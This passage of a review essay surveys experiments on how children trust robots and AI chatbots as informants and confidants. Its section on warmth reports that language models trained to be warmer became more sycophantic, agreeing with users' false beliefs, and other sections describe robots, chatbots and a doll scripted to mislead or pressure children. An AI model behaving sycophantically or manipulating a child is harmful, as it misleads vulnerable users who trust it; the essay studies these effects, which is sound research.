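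Perhaps whether a robot seems to have a mind matters most at age 3, when children are still unsure what kind of thing a robot is. By 5, they can regard a robot as a machine and still believe what it says. A safeguard that only reminds school-age children that a chatbot is a machine would therefore leave much of their epistemic trust in place.

### Robots against people

Children have to weigh what an AI companion tells them against what parents, teachers and friends say, so experiments with a robot and a human are closer to their real choices than experiments with two robots. Baumann and colleagues had a robot name familiar objects correctly while a human named them incorrectly, and then had both name new objects. Five-year-olds learned significantly more from the robot, while three-year-olds accepted names from both equally often.

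An experiment without any speech makes it less likely that the younger children were undecided because they had lost track of who was right. In *Do preschoolers trust a competent robot pointer?* (2024), a robot pointed at a toy in a transparent box while a human pointed at an empty one. Later, both pointed at opaque boxes. Three-year-olds correctly judged that the robot had been the accurate one, and they asked it for help more often than the human. But once both had pointed, they followed the human as often as the robot.

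In two studies reported in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), 3-year-olds noticed accuracy but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human. The 5-year-olds sided with the accurate robot, even though it showed very little agency.

Two larger studies appear to disagree about whom children favour. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more than an inaccurate robot informant*, tested 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore. Each child met only one informant, a NAO robot or a human who, according to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, matched the robot's movements. The informant named familiar objects either correctly or incorrectly and then offered names for new ones. Children of all ages trusted the accurate robot about as much as the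 accurate human. When the informant had been wrong, the younger children trusted the human more than the robot, while the older children made no such distinction. (Neuroscience News' *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans* gives the dividing line as the median age, 4.58 years.)

Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 online videos of a human and a robot together. In some videos both named familiar objects correctly, and in others only one did. The children preferred to believe whichever had been right, but when both had been right, they tended to believe the robot. They also liked the robot better overall.

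These findings conflict less than they seem to. The gap in the Singapore study was between two inaccurate informants, while the preference in the online study was between two accurate ones. The designs also measure different things. A child with a single accurate informant can accept nearly every name it gives, so a mild preference for robots would hardly show in her answers. But when she hears a human and a robot disagree, she has to reject one of them, and a mild preference can decide many of her choices. Children with the same mild preference could therefore trust accurate humans and robots equally in the first study and clearly favor robots in the second.

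However, the number of informants does not explain why younger children were so forgiving of inaccurate humans, since this finding appeared whether children met one informant or two. In Geng and colleagues' study, each child met one informant, and children generally trusted humans, even those who had been wrong. *Children's social and cognitive interactions with robots*, a symposium summary from the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD), describes a study that paired a robot with a human. The 3-year-olds always trusted the human too much, and older children preferred whichever was more reliable.

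Country does not seem to be the main reason either. Baumann's 3-year-olds were Canadian, and *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar tendency in Italy. Ninety-four children aged 3 to 9 played a guessing game in person with either a human or a NAO robot. An experimenter hid a doll under one of two boxes, the partner guessed first, and the researchers counted how many rounds passed before the child followed the partner's guess three times in a row. Overall, the children treated the two partners alike, but the 3-year-olds tended to trust the human more and the 7-year-olds the robot.

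Age probably explains more of the difference. In *Children's Trust in Technological and Human Informants*, 4-year-olds preferred to seek information from a human, while 5-year-olds showed an increasing preference for a technological source. The online study included children up to age 6, and the older ones may account for much of the preference it found for the robot.

Novelty is another possible explanation. Dolan (2024) lists it among the limitations of *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, along with the use of video instead of live robots. Talking robots were presumably also new to children in Singapore in 2017 and 2018, when Li and Yow collected their data, yet the children there gave the robot no extra trust. If novelty matters, it may matter mainly when children have to choose between informants. To settle the question, a single study would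 need to vary the number of informants and let some of the children get used to the robot first.

Stower and colleagues also asked the children why informants made mistakes. The children said that an unreliable human was doing things on purpose, but did not say this of an unreliable robot. In the model of knowledge and intent, a human's error can lower a child's estimate of both, while a robot's error lowers only the estimate of its knowledge. This is a fair way to think about a faulty toy, but it would mislead a child about a product whose wrong answers served the company that made it, because she would not consider that anyone intended them.

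### Errors and apologies

Flanagan and colleagues tracked trust from one answer to the next as a partner who had given correct answers began giving wrong ones. In their study, 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults played a word-guessing game on a screen with either a NAO robot or a young woman as a partner. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three invented names for an object, and the player then chose a name and learned whether it was right. A player choosing at random would match the partner a third of the time. The partner's suggestions were right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

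After making an error, the partner said "oops I made a mistake", said this and added "I am so sorry", or pointed and said "ha ha I told you the wrong one". The table gives the share of players who followed the partner's suggestion, as a range across the groups.

| Point in the game | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| First round, before any feedback | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| After one wrong answer | 57–68% | 75–96% |
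| After two wrong answers | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| After three wrong answers | 11–25% | 32–46% |

At first, most of the children followed a partner they knew nothing about, and they trusted the robot as much as the woman. One error barely reduced trust in either partner. After the second, the children's trust collapsed, while many adults kept following a partner that had been wrong three times in a row. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that adults don't expect a few errors to continue because they have met more people and machines with mixed records. The adults also played without an experimenter present, which leaves some doubt about how much they cared.

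The 6- and 7-year-olds lost more trust than the adults, and they trusted the partner less than the younger children did throughout the game, even while it was still right. School could explain this, since children start having their answers marked at around that age. The results mean that trust in machines need not rise or fall steadily with age.

Children of all ages turned quickly against a partner that boasted of misleading them. Adults also recognised the malice, but their choices hardly changed.

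The apology had its clearest effect on the older children. They were less willing than younger children to keep trusting a robot that only admitted its mistake, but they trusted it more if it also said sorry. The odds of an older child following the robot after it apologized were about three times the odds of following the woman after she gave the same apology, by the researchers' estimate. The researchers propose that older children hear a person's apology as good manners, but take a robot's as sincere because they don't expect robots to have manners.

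Each time the robot said "I am so sorry", its next answer was also wrong, so the children who were reassured by the apology lost the next round. An apology normally indicates regret and some intention to do better, but this one was scripted. If the finding is right, this is a small, clear case of exploitable trust. The estimate is very rough, with a plausible range from barely any difference to ten times the odds. It rests on about 14 older children in each group and comes from an analysis the researchers chose after registering a different plan.

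### Timing, movement and descriptions of feelings

Part of a robot's appeal comes from how it behaves, even before children know whether it is right. Geiskkovitch and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Breazeal and colleagues in which children believed a robot that gave information at the right moment more than one whose timing was off. In people, good timing is a reasonable sign of attention, because someone who answers on cue has usually been listening. But a programmer can produce the same timing with software that detects a pause in the child's speech, which may not make the robot's answer any better.

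Li, Mao and colleagues, in *Appearance, Behaviour, and Emotion*, compared the effects of movement and facial expression on children's trust with those of looks. Their task comes closer to social trust than the naming experiments do. Children aged 4 to 6 each had four gold coins and decided how many to give to a partner, knowing that the coins they gave would triple in value and that the partner might return some, all or none. In one study, 180 children played with a human or one of two robots, which appeared either as a still picture or on a video call. In another study, which added facial expressions to the comparison, 271 children played with a human or one of three other robots.

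Movement raised the number of coins that children gave and expected back more than appearance did, and emotional expression had the strongest effect. Li and colleagues interpret this as children exercising agency, meaning that they made their own considered decisions. But the children may instead have been swayed by an irrelevant cue, since a robot's program determines whether it returns coins, and an expressive face carries no information about that.

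A robot's appearance can also suggest expertise, even though it doesn't show what the robot knows. In another study in the SRCD symposium, a robot tutor that looked like a human or an animal taught 5-year-olds about humans or animals. The children learned more when the robot's appearance matched the subject.

Describing a robot's inner life takes only a sentence or two and requires no hardware. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, tested how such descriptions affect children aged 6 to 9. The children saw pictures of NAO robots that differed only in colour. An experimenter told them that one robot had a mind and could remember things, make choices and talk. Another had a heart and could feel love, be happy or sad and know what was nice or mean. A third had a body that could get hungry, tired or sick, and the fourth had none of these abilities. In the second of the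 three studies, 96 children answered questions that checked whether they had understood the descriptions, then rated each robot from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

| Average rating | Mind | Heart | Body | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How smart is it? | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 | 0.79 |
| How nice is it? | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 | 1.56 |
| Would you like to learn from it? | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 0.99 |
| Would you want to be friends with it? | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.27 |

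Children rated a robot higher on every question if it had any human quality, even one unrelated to the question. For example, they rated the robot that got hungry as smarter than the one with no abilities. Older children were better at separating these qualities. By about nine and a half, they no longer thought that the robots with a heart or a body were smarter than the robot with no abilities. They also rated most of the robots as less nice than younger children did, but ratings of how nice the robot with a heart was did not change with age. Older children seem less inclined to assume that a machine with feelings is clever, but they still assume that it is kind.

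The third study tested whether these impressions affected children's choices. Half of another 96 children heard pairs of robots give different names for new objects. From about age seven and a half, they believed the robot with a mind over the robot with a heart more often than chance. The other half heard that each robot had donated some stickers, toys or cookies to a box for children who had none, and they chose whose donation to copy. These children had no preference between the robot with a mind and the robot with a heart at any age, even though the robot with a heart seemed nicer.

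That is mildly reassuring, though the donation task is a weak test of social trust. The children did not know how much either robot had given, so they could not tell which was more generous. The researchers also did not ask whether the children would confide in a robot. The descriptions came from an adult experimenter, whom the children had good reason to believe. A companion that describes its own feelings is a less independent source, so children may discount what it says about itself.

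### Confidence and other gaps

None of these experiments compared a robot that sounded sure with one that sounded unsure, although sounding sure won human speakers some belief straight away. Both of Geiskkovitch's robots used the same formula whether they were right or wrong: "I think that's a ball. Yes, that's a ball." Flanagan's robot and human both introduced every suggestion with "I think". The researchers kept the wording fixed to isolate accuracy or the reaction to an error. It is therefore unclear whether a confident voice helps a robot as much as it helps a person, or whether children would hear a hesitant robot as honest or as broken. The nearest evidence is the admission of a mistake in Flanagan's game, which came only after the child had learned the right answer from the screen.

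Many of the comparisons also rest on few children. Flanagan and colleagues had 28 in each of their six groups, and Geng and colleagues had about 30. A strong preference for accuracy can be detected in groups of that size, but it is hard to tell how the preference changes with age or with a robot's manner. Several of the finer age differences could shrink or disappear in a larger sample. The families were not typical either. In Flanagan's study, 98% of the main caregivers had a college degree, and all of the children had a computer at home.

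Most of the experiments, like those with human speakers, used invented names for objects, so the children had little at stake and no beliefs of their own to defend. Flanagan and colleagues cite earlier research in which children's trust in technology varied across subjects, including personal and moral questions. It may be hard to predict whether a child who prefers an accurate robot's name for an object, such as "ferber", would also take its advice on a quarrel with her sister.

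The children also had little time to get used to the robot, since Flanagan's game lasted about ten minutes and Di Dio's between ten and twenty. Longer contact could weaken trust as the novelty wears off and errors add up, or strengthen it as the robot becomes familiar. The 3-year-olds who kept trusting a familiar teacher after she made mistakes give some reason to expect trust to grow.

Finally, the robots followed scripts. They gave each answer once and left the child to choose, without the pressure that robots apply in experiments on conformity. Scripts make the results comparable, because every child meets the same errors in the same order. But they also mean that children can't get answers to follow-up questions, which are one of the ordinary ways to find out whether an informant knows what it is talking about. In Flanagan's game both partners were recordings, so a child who asked why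 the object was called a "lorp" would have got no answer.

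## Experiments with AI chatbots

A chatbot that runs on a language model can answer follow-up questions that the scripted robots could not. This makes it a more realistic informant but harder to study, because two children who ask the same question may get different replies. Some researchers accept this and let children talk to a live chatbot. Others have children read a conversation written in advance, which keeps the wording the same for everyone but means the children don't talk to the chatbot themselves.

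### A parent or ChatGPT

Kim Astor and Gustaf Gredebäck of Uppsala University, with two independent researchers, had children choose whether to ask ChatGPT or their own parent. Their study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026, and SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) summarises it. Seventy Swedish children took part, half aged six and half aged eight. For each of 21 questions, a child could call their mother or father, who was waiting in a nearby room, or ask ChatGPT's voice mode on an iPad. Only the chosen source would answer.

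Seven questions were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were personal, such as what the child's first word was. The other seven were about reading people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing. For each kind of question, a child's score could range from −7 (always chose the parent) to +7 (always chose ChatGPT). The table also gives the share of questions that went to ChatGPT, assuming the score is the number of questions a child took to ChatGPT minus the number taken to the parent.

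| Kind of question | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 2.23 (66%) | 2.09 (65%) |
| About other people | 2.74 (70%) | 2.83 (70%) |
| Personal | −2.60 (31%) | −4.26 (20%) |

The researchers had expected children to favor ChatGPT for factual questions and their parents for personal ones. They made no prediction about questions about other people, because children might have thought that only humans can explain feelings. The children treated these questions much like factual questions about the moon. One child said that the AI "knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me".

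The wording may have favored ChatGPT, because a parent's knowledge of the child's classmates is of little use when the question is about "someone" who stares and not a particular person. A girl who wants to know why her best friend has stopped talking to her might prefer to ask her mother, who has met the friend, or she might still prefer ChatGPT because it won't worry or phone the friend's parents.

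Most of the children (82%) said that ChatGPT could make mistakes. The figure was 94% among the eight-year-olds, which implies about 70% among the six-year-olds. Yet 51% of all the children said the AI knew the most, 26% said it and their parents knew the same amount, and 23% said their parents knew the most. Only one of the 35 eight-year-olds thought a parent knew more. Astor and colleagues call it a "developmental paradox" that the older children were more aware that the AI makes errors, yet rated it higher relative to their parents.

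This is hardly a paradox if children are comparing two fallible sources. One six-year-old said, "Everyone can make mistakes." The older children's higher opinion of the AI also barely affected their behavior, since both age groups took almost the same share of factual questions to it. Another six-year-old said of the AI's mistakes, "Yes, he just lied." That child thought the error was intentional, unlike the children in the robot experiments, who thought that unreliable humans acted on purpose but unreliable robots did not.

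The researchers acknowledge several limits. They tested one AI system in one fairly homogeneous university city, tested the two age groups at different times, and did not ask the children why they chose as they did. Before the test, each child had chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes, and the researchers had told it the child's name and interests. The parents had no such warm-up, though they had known the child for years. The children may also have found ChatGPT new and exciting. They can ask a parent something any day, so choosing the iPad in a laboratory may partly mean they wanted another turn with it.

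### Asking and believing

Research with older devices suggests that the split between facts and personal matters is not unique to ChatGPT. In *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, 40 children aged 4 to 5 and 40 aged 7 to 8 heard an unfamiliar voice assistant and a human answer several kinds of questions. The older children trusted the assistant more than the human for facts, but trusted the human more for personal information. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), the psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman report that by age 7, children in their studies often preferred technological sources to peers, teachers and other adults for science facts, current events and even predictions about the future. No device has special access to the future, so the children may have assumed that a source known for getting facts right could also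 answer questions that have no known answer.

In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) let 30 children aged 5 and 6 choose whether to learn about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo or from a person. The children preferred the device but did not trust it more than the person. The children in Astor's study only chose whom to ask, so their scores don't show whom they would have believed if ChatGPT and their mother had disagreed.

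Children's trust in a chatbot also depends on the subject and on who else they could ask. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student project at the University of Michigan, 125 children aged 7 to 14 said whom they would rather ask about their own health. They chose a doctor over a chatbot in 98% of their responses. Children this age evidently don't regard a chatbot as the best source on everything, but a doctor is about the strongest alternative they could be offered. Few children can consult a doctor at bedtime, when the practical options are a chatbot, a tired parent or nobody.

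### Relational and transparent wording

The children in Astor's study all heard ChatGPT speak in the same lively voice, so we can't tell from their choices how much its manner influenced them. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) varied a chatbot's manner but kept the situation the same. They recruited 284 pairs in the United States, each made up of a parent and an adolescent aged 11 to 15. Each person read two conversations between a student and a chatbot, in random order. In both, group members have ignored the student's ideas for a school project, and the chatbot encourages the student to talk to them about it.

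One conversation used a relational style, with wording that expressed feeling, closeness and commitment, such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other used a transparent style, which was still supportive but said that the chatbot was an AI without feelings. A typical line began, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting". The adolescents read these exchanges but didn't chat with either chatbot. After each one, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5.

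| Adolescents' average rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The wording affected closeness far more than trust. The gap in closeness was two and a half times the gap in trust, and still about twice as large after allowing for the wider spread of closeness ratings. The researchers repeated the analysis seven times, each time adjusting for a different background factor, such as how often the adolescent used ChatGPT. The effect on closeness remained statistically significant every time, but the effect on trust lost significance in three of the seven analyses.

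An adolescent can therefore feel much closer to a chatbot without trusting it much more. But the trust rating is hard to interpret, because adolescents gave it on a single item from "I cannot trust" to "I can trust". Some may have been thinking of the advice and others of whether the chatbot would keep a secret. Both chatbots also gave the same mild advice that a school counsellor might give, which left readers little to doubt. An experiment on epistemic trust would need the two chatbots to make claims that could be false.

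The adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study probably found the transparent chatbot slightly less helpful than the relational one, though they still thought it helpful, rating it 3.88 out of 5. The researchers conclude that the two styles were similarly helpful, which would mean designers could make a chatbot honest about feelings without making it less helpful, but their evidence is weak. The relational chatbot's lead in helpfulness was larger than its lead in trust, and they count the trust difference as a real effect. The helpfulness gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance in the main analysis (*p* = 0.08) and was clearly significant when they adjusted for use of companion apps or for any mental health diagnosis.

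It is also unclear which words produced the effects. The transparent chatbot mentions research and describes what "many students" feel, while the relational one says it is proud of the student. The student's lines differ too, starting with "Today was awful" in one version and "Today wasn't good" in the other. The researchers acknowledge that the styles are hard to separate from tone and may differ in perceived warmth. An adolescent who felt less close to the transparent chatbot might have been reacting to its statement about feelings or to its stiff wording.

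### Who preferred the relational style

After reading both conversations, the adolescents said which chatbot they would rather use. Excluding the 31 who wanted neither or weren't sure, 66.8% chose the relational chatbot, 13.8% chose the transparent one and 19.4% thought them equally good. Parents choosing for their child were more cautious, with 53.4% picking the relational chatbot and 28.8% the transparent one.

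The questionnaire may partly explain the gap between the generations. The parents' answer options described the chatbots as the friendly "best-friend" chatbot and the honest "helper" chatbot, while the adolescents' options called them A and B. An undecided parent therefore had a reason to pick the one called honest. Even so, more than half of the parents preferred the chatbot that said it cared.

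Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot tended to have poorer relationships and more distress. Scores on these questionnaires average 50 in the general population, with a standard deviation of 10. Parents' ratings of family relationships averaged 46.6 for adolescents who chose the relational chatbot and 51.9 for those who chose the transparent one. Adolescents' ratings of their own anxiety averaged 51.3 in the relational group and 44.9 in the transparent group. The relational group also reported more stress than the transparent group, and their parents rated their friendships lower than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. There was no clear difference in depressive symptoms.

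Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style especially appeals to vulnerable adolescents. This matches the direction of the differences, but it could wrongly suggest that the adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot were unusually anxious. They made up two-thirds of those who expressed a view, and their anxiety was close to the population average. The unusual group was the only 35 or so adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot, who were less anxious than average. Preferring a chatbot that says "I'm always here" is too common to identify the few adolescents who might come to depend on one.

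The study also cannot show that loneliness or anxiety creates the preference, since it measured them all at the same time. It is also unclear how far judgements about a written conversation carry over to a real one. Reading that a chatbot cares about another student is different from receiving that message yourself after a bad day. Repetition might strengthen the effect, or a live chatbot might spoil it by forgetting what the student said two minutes earlier. In discussing adult users, Kim and colleagues cite a longitudinal study that suggests strengthening, because people felt a stronger social bond with a relational chatbot than with a non-relational one after a week of use.

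### What children will tell a machine

Closeness matters partly because people tell more to those they feel close to. But an experiment on child witnesses shows that children will also talk freely to a language model they have no relationship with. HEUNI, a crime-prevention institute affiliated with the United Nations, describes the research in *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026). Language models and human interviewers questioned children about a staged event. In the first of two experiments, the children talked more to the models and gave them more detailed answers, although they rated the two kinds of interviewer similarly.

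The children's willingness to talk is weaker evidence of social trust than confiding a secret would be, because they were describing an event the researchers had arranged and had nothing private to protect. The result still suggests that a machine can draw out a good deal of information from children even when they don't judge it to be friendlier than a person.

Children may also give little thought to where that information goes. Girouard and Gelman, writing for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, describe studies in which children aged 4 to 17 and adults judged whether it was acceptable to track someone else's belongings. Before about age 11, children thought almost entirely about how tracking helps find lost things. They were also untroubled when a stranger looked at photos that another person had stored online. Some held the owner responsible; one said, "Well if they put it there then they know".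 Nobody has shown that children reason the same way about chatbots, but a ten-year-old who does might see a private chat as between herself and a friendly character, and blame herself if someone else read it.

### Warmth at the expense of accuracy

A chatbot's warm manner is more of a concern if it also affects what the chatbot says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) examined this effect in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. They trained five language models further to make their replies warmer and more empathetic, then compared each with its original version on tasks where wrong answers could do harm. The experiments used written prompts, and no children took part.

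The warm versions of the chatbots had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They more often gave wrong facts, offered poor medical advice and promoted conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user's message expressed sadness. Yet they did about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability, so a developer who checked only those tests could miss the problem.

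The results suggest that a warm chatbot may be less likely to correct a user. One possible reason is that people often soften or withhold corrections when they are being kind, so a model that learns to imitate kind replies may also learn to be sycophantic. For example, if an eleven-year-old writes that she is sad because she is stupid and failed a test, she needs the chatbot to dispute that she is stupid, and a warm one may be less likely to do so.

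Training these models to be warm made their answers less reliable, so a child who trusted a model more because of its warmth would be putting more trust in a less accurate model. However, the effects on trust and accuracy come from different studies, and nobody has yet measured both in the same group of children. Retraining a model is also a bigger change than writing a friendly persona for it, and developers can reward accuracy and warmth together. The experiments show that training for warmth can reduce accuracy if developers don't guard against the loss, but they don't show that every warm chatbot is less accurate.

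### Chatbots that children build

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, from September 2026, let children decide how confident a chatbot should sound, a quality none of the robot experiments varied. In workshops, 115 learners from second grade to high school built 119 chatbots. They gave each one a purpose, a personality and rules, and set sliders to low, medium or high, which the researchers scored from 1 to 3.

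The chatbot hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" when the confidence slider was low, and stated its answers flatly when it was high. The transparency slider controlled how openly the chatbot explained its limits and sources. Both sliders began at medium. The table gives the average final settings.

| | Grades 2–3 (44 chatbots) | Ages 10–13 (58 chatbots) | Ages 14–18 (17 chatbots) |
|---|---|---|---|
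| Confidence | 2.68 | 2.62 | 2.29 |
| Transparency | 2.18 | 2.28 | 2.59 |

The younger two groups made their chatbots sound more confident, while the oldest group made theirs more open about their limits. None of the youngest children's chatbots had low confidence. This fits the experiments with human speakers, in which young children did not value honest expressions of uncertainty. But the youngest learners attended a summer school, the middle group a two-day camp and the oldest a six-week online course, so the difference may come from the teaching as much as from age. For this reason, the researchers treat the age comparisons as exploratory.

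The workshops taught learners that chatbots can give fluent but false answers. The software introduced such errors without warning when a learner's instructions were vague. Surveys of the older two groups found that they knew more about the problem afterwards, but some of them still set confidence high. As with the children who said ChatGPT could be wrong and asked it anyway, knowing about errors did not determine how they wanted to use the chatbot.

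Of the middle group's 34 hobby chatbots, five were designed to give wrong answers and five to give nonsense or go off topic. One student turned confidence all the way up on one of these chatbots so that it would seem sure it was right "even if they're not", and set it to medium on a study chatbot so that it would accept corrections. This student understood that a chatbot can be made to sound confident whether or not it is right, which is easier to see when setting the confidence slider than when listening to the chatbot.

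Another student, who had also built one chatbot to mislead, called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do". This is a reasonable use of the word for a builder, but a poor standard for a user, who didn't choose the purpose and may not know it. By that standard, a companion designed to keep a child talking would be trustworthy even if it kept her from sleeping. The chatbots often failed to meet the standard, too. When the researchers had a language model score the replies of 61 chatbots, it rated only 45% of the messages as adequately serving the purpose that the learner had written.

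Children who build a chatbot show how they think it should sound, but not which chatbots they would believe. For evidence about belief, *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* cites another team's experiment, in which learners adopted a chatbot's wrong answers less often when it expressed uncertainty. This is compatible with the finding that young children give hesitant people no credit, because a listener can be more careful with a hedged answer without thinking better of the speaker.

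### Telling stories with a parent

Younger children often use technology with a parent, who may change how they understand it. Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, studied 23 children aged 5 and 6 using Fluffo, an animated red panda whose words came from GPT-4. Each child told a story with Fluffo, with a parent, and then with both, for up to ten minutes each time. A researcher checked each of Fluffo's replies before the software spoke it.

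Afterwards, the children answered questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do, which measured anthropomorphism rather than trust. On a scale of 0 to 5, Fluffo averaged 4.44 for knowing and learning, 4.00 for seeing and hearing, and 3.57 for having feelings. Parents scored between 4.8 and 5 on all three. Only two of the children had used an AI chatbot before, so Fluffo's high ratings came from an animated face and a short conversation. Children who saw Fluffo as more human-like did not take more turns in the conversation or prefer it more as a partner, though a study this small could easily miss such a link.

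The children also wore caps that measured blood flow near the front of the brain, a rough indicator of activity there. Eighteen provided usable data. Kim and colleagues looked at an area that becomes active when people think about what someone else knows or intends. Children who thought Fluffo could see and hear had more activity there when alone with Fluffo (a correlation of 0.68) and less when their parent joined in (−0.66). The researchers suggest that a parent helps the child interpret the chatbot, so the child has less to work out.

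Those two correlations may be only one finding. The analysis measured activity in each session against the average of all three, so a child who was above that average with Fluffo alone had to be below it in at least one other session. The session with both partners always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new and the children may have been tired. Lower activity in that session could have come from the parent's presence, the session order or boredom.

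Children with more activity in this area while alone with Fluffo also tended to say they felt more scared at the end. But few children were scared at all, since the average rating was 1.27 and the lowest was 1. They gave these ratings after the final session with their parent, so it is unclear what had scared those few.

The children's preferences are easier to interpret. When the researchers asked 20 of them whom they would like to tell a story with next time, 10 chose Fluffo and their parent together, 6 chose Fluffo alone and 3 chose their parent alone. The session with both was the most recent, which may have influenced their answers, but at this age most of those who wanted Fluffo again also wanted their parent there.

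## Experiments in which a machine tries to influence a child

In most of the experiments so far, a machine gave its answer and the child could accept or reject it. In a smaller set, the machine put more pressure on the child by contradicting what she could see, urging her to do something an adult had forbidden, or asking about private matters. These experiments come closer to manipulation, although the researchers chose harmless goals.

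### Three robots and an easy question

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch published an experiment in which each student sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the group was secretly working for Asch, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with them on about a third of those rounds. Vollmer, Read and colleagues replaced Asch's helpers with robots in *Children conform, adults resist* (2018).

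The researchers tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 in an empty classroom at a primary school in Plymouth, England, and told them the task was an "eye test". Twenty-one children judged the lines alone. The other 22 sat at a table with three NAO robots. On each of 18 questions, the robots turned to the screen, paused for about a second and gave their answers aloud, and then the child answered. The researchers also programmed the robots to look at the child now and then for a second and a half, to add some social pressure. On 12 of the questions, all three robots gave the same wrong answer.

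Children working alone scored 87%, and those with the robots scored 75%, according to the University of Plymouth. When a child and the robots were both wrong, the child gave the robots' answer 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random between the two wrong lines. On the six questions the robots got right, children with the robots did no worse than those working alone, so distraction alone does not explain the lower overall score.

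The effect was modest. The published statistics imply that when the robots were wrong, the children gave 65 wrong answers out of 264, and 48 of those 65 copied the robots. Children working alone also got about one question in eight wrong, so the robots added roughly one and a half mistakes per child over 12 questions. The children contradicted all three robots more than four times out of five.

Sixty adults did the same task alone, with three people or with three robots. The people led them into errors, 83% of which matched the group's answer, but the robots had no measurable effect. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) note in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* that most other studies, but not all, have found the same resistance in adults. Vollmer and colleagues did not test children with three other children, because it is hard to get children to play the part convincingly. It is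 therefore unclear whether robots put more or less pressure on a child than classmates do.

A child who names the wrong line aloud may still know which one is right. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes two experiments with human groups that separated what children say from what they think. In one, by Haun and Tomasello, 4-year-olds conformed more when they spoke in front of others than when they pointed in private. In the other, by Corriveau and Harris, children repeated a group of adults' wrong choice of the longest line, but relied on what they saw when they needed the longest piece to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. The children in Plymouth gave all their answers aloud in front of the robots, so their errors are better evidence of compliance than of belief. Compliance without belief can still do harm, for example when a child gives away a password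 to please a machine.

The children may also have been deferring to the adult who introduced the robots by name and treated them as fellow participants. Vollmer and colleagues reply that this would still be social pressure, because robots usually belong to someone and can carry that person's authority. A companion that a parent has bought and set up could carry the parent's authority in the same way.

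### One robot that argues

González-Oliveras and colleagues tested whether a single robot could influence students by arguing with them. The participants were 22 Swedish students from one technical class, with an average age of 16.5, and 19 were male. Each worked through a three-part geometry problem with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. One of two experimenters in the room chose the robot's lines from a script without the students knowing.

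The robot cooperated on the first two parts. On the third, each student produced evidence for the right answer, that one angle was twice another, and the robot then said that it was four times as large. Three students agreed at once. The robot debated the other 19, using up to six prepared arguments, and 11 gave in while eight held out. Some arguments appealed to logic and some to how the diagram looked. Another was "Y is four times a; do you remember that?", which gives no reason for the claim and invites the student to doubt his own memory.

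The students who gave in seemed to grow less certain and more trusting of the robot's information during the debate. In the robot experiments with younger children, the children stopped trusting a robot that gave wrong answers, but they saw the right answer on a screen after each round. The students could ask only the robot, which kept insisting it was right, and a child alone with a chatbot is usually in the same position.

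That 14 of the 22 students agreed is striking, but the researchers didn't test the same arguments from a classmate or on paper, so the robot may have added little to the arguments themselves. Some students may also have agreed just to finish. The researchers treat the study as a source of hypotheses, including that students who think they are good at maths resist better and that frequent users of AI chatbots resist less.

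### A doll that approves of hitting

Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018), in *My Doll Says It's OK*, tested whether a toy could change children's judgements of right and wrong, which are harder to check than judgements about lines and angles. They then tested whether the toy could get children to disobey. The toy was My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that looks and sounds like a toddler. It couldn't see or move, and a researcher controlled its speech from a phone.

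Forty children aged 4 to 10 first watched five short videos on a tablet and judged whether the act in each was "OK or not OK". Two videos were about moral wrongs (teasing and hitting another child), and three were about breaking conventions, such as standing up during story time. Some of the children then played noughts and crosses with the doll and others with a friendly adult, while a control group had no partner. All the children then answered the questions again. For those with a partner, the doll or adult said each act was OK before the child answered, but did not argue if the child disagreed.

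In the second test, a researcher gave the child a box with a treat inside, asked her not to look, and left the room for five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to open it, starting with "There is a surprise in the box!" and ending with a direct instruction to look inside.

| | No partner | Adult | Doll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who judged the acts | 14 | 14 | 12 |
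| Children who waited with the box | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| Average wait (out of 5 minutes) | 4 min 53 s | 3 min 51 s | 4 min 58 s |

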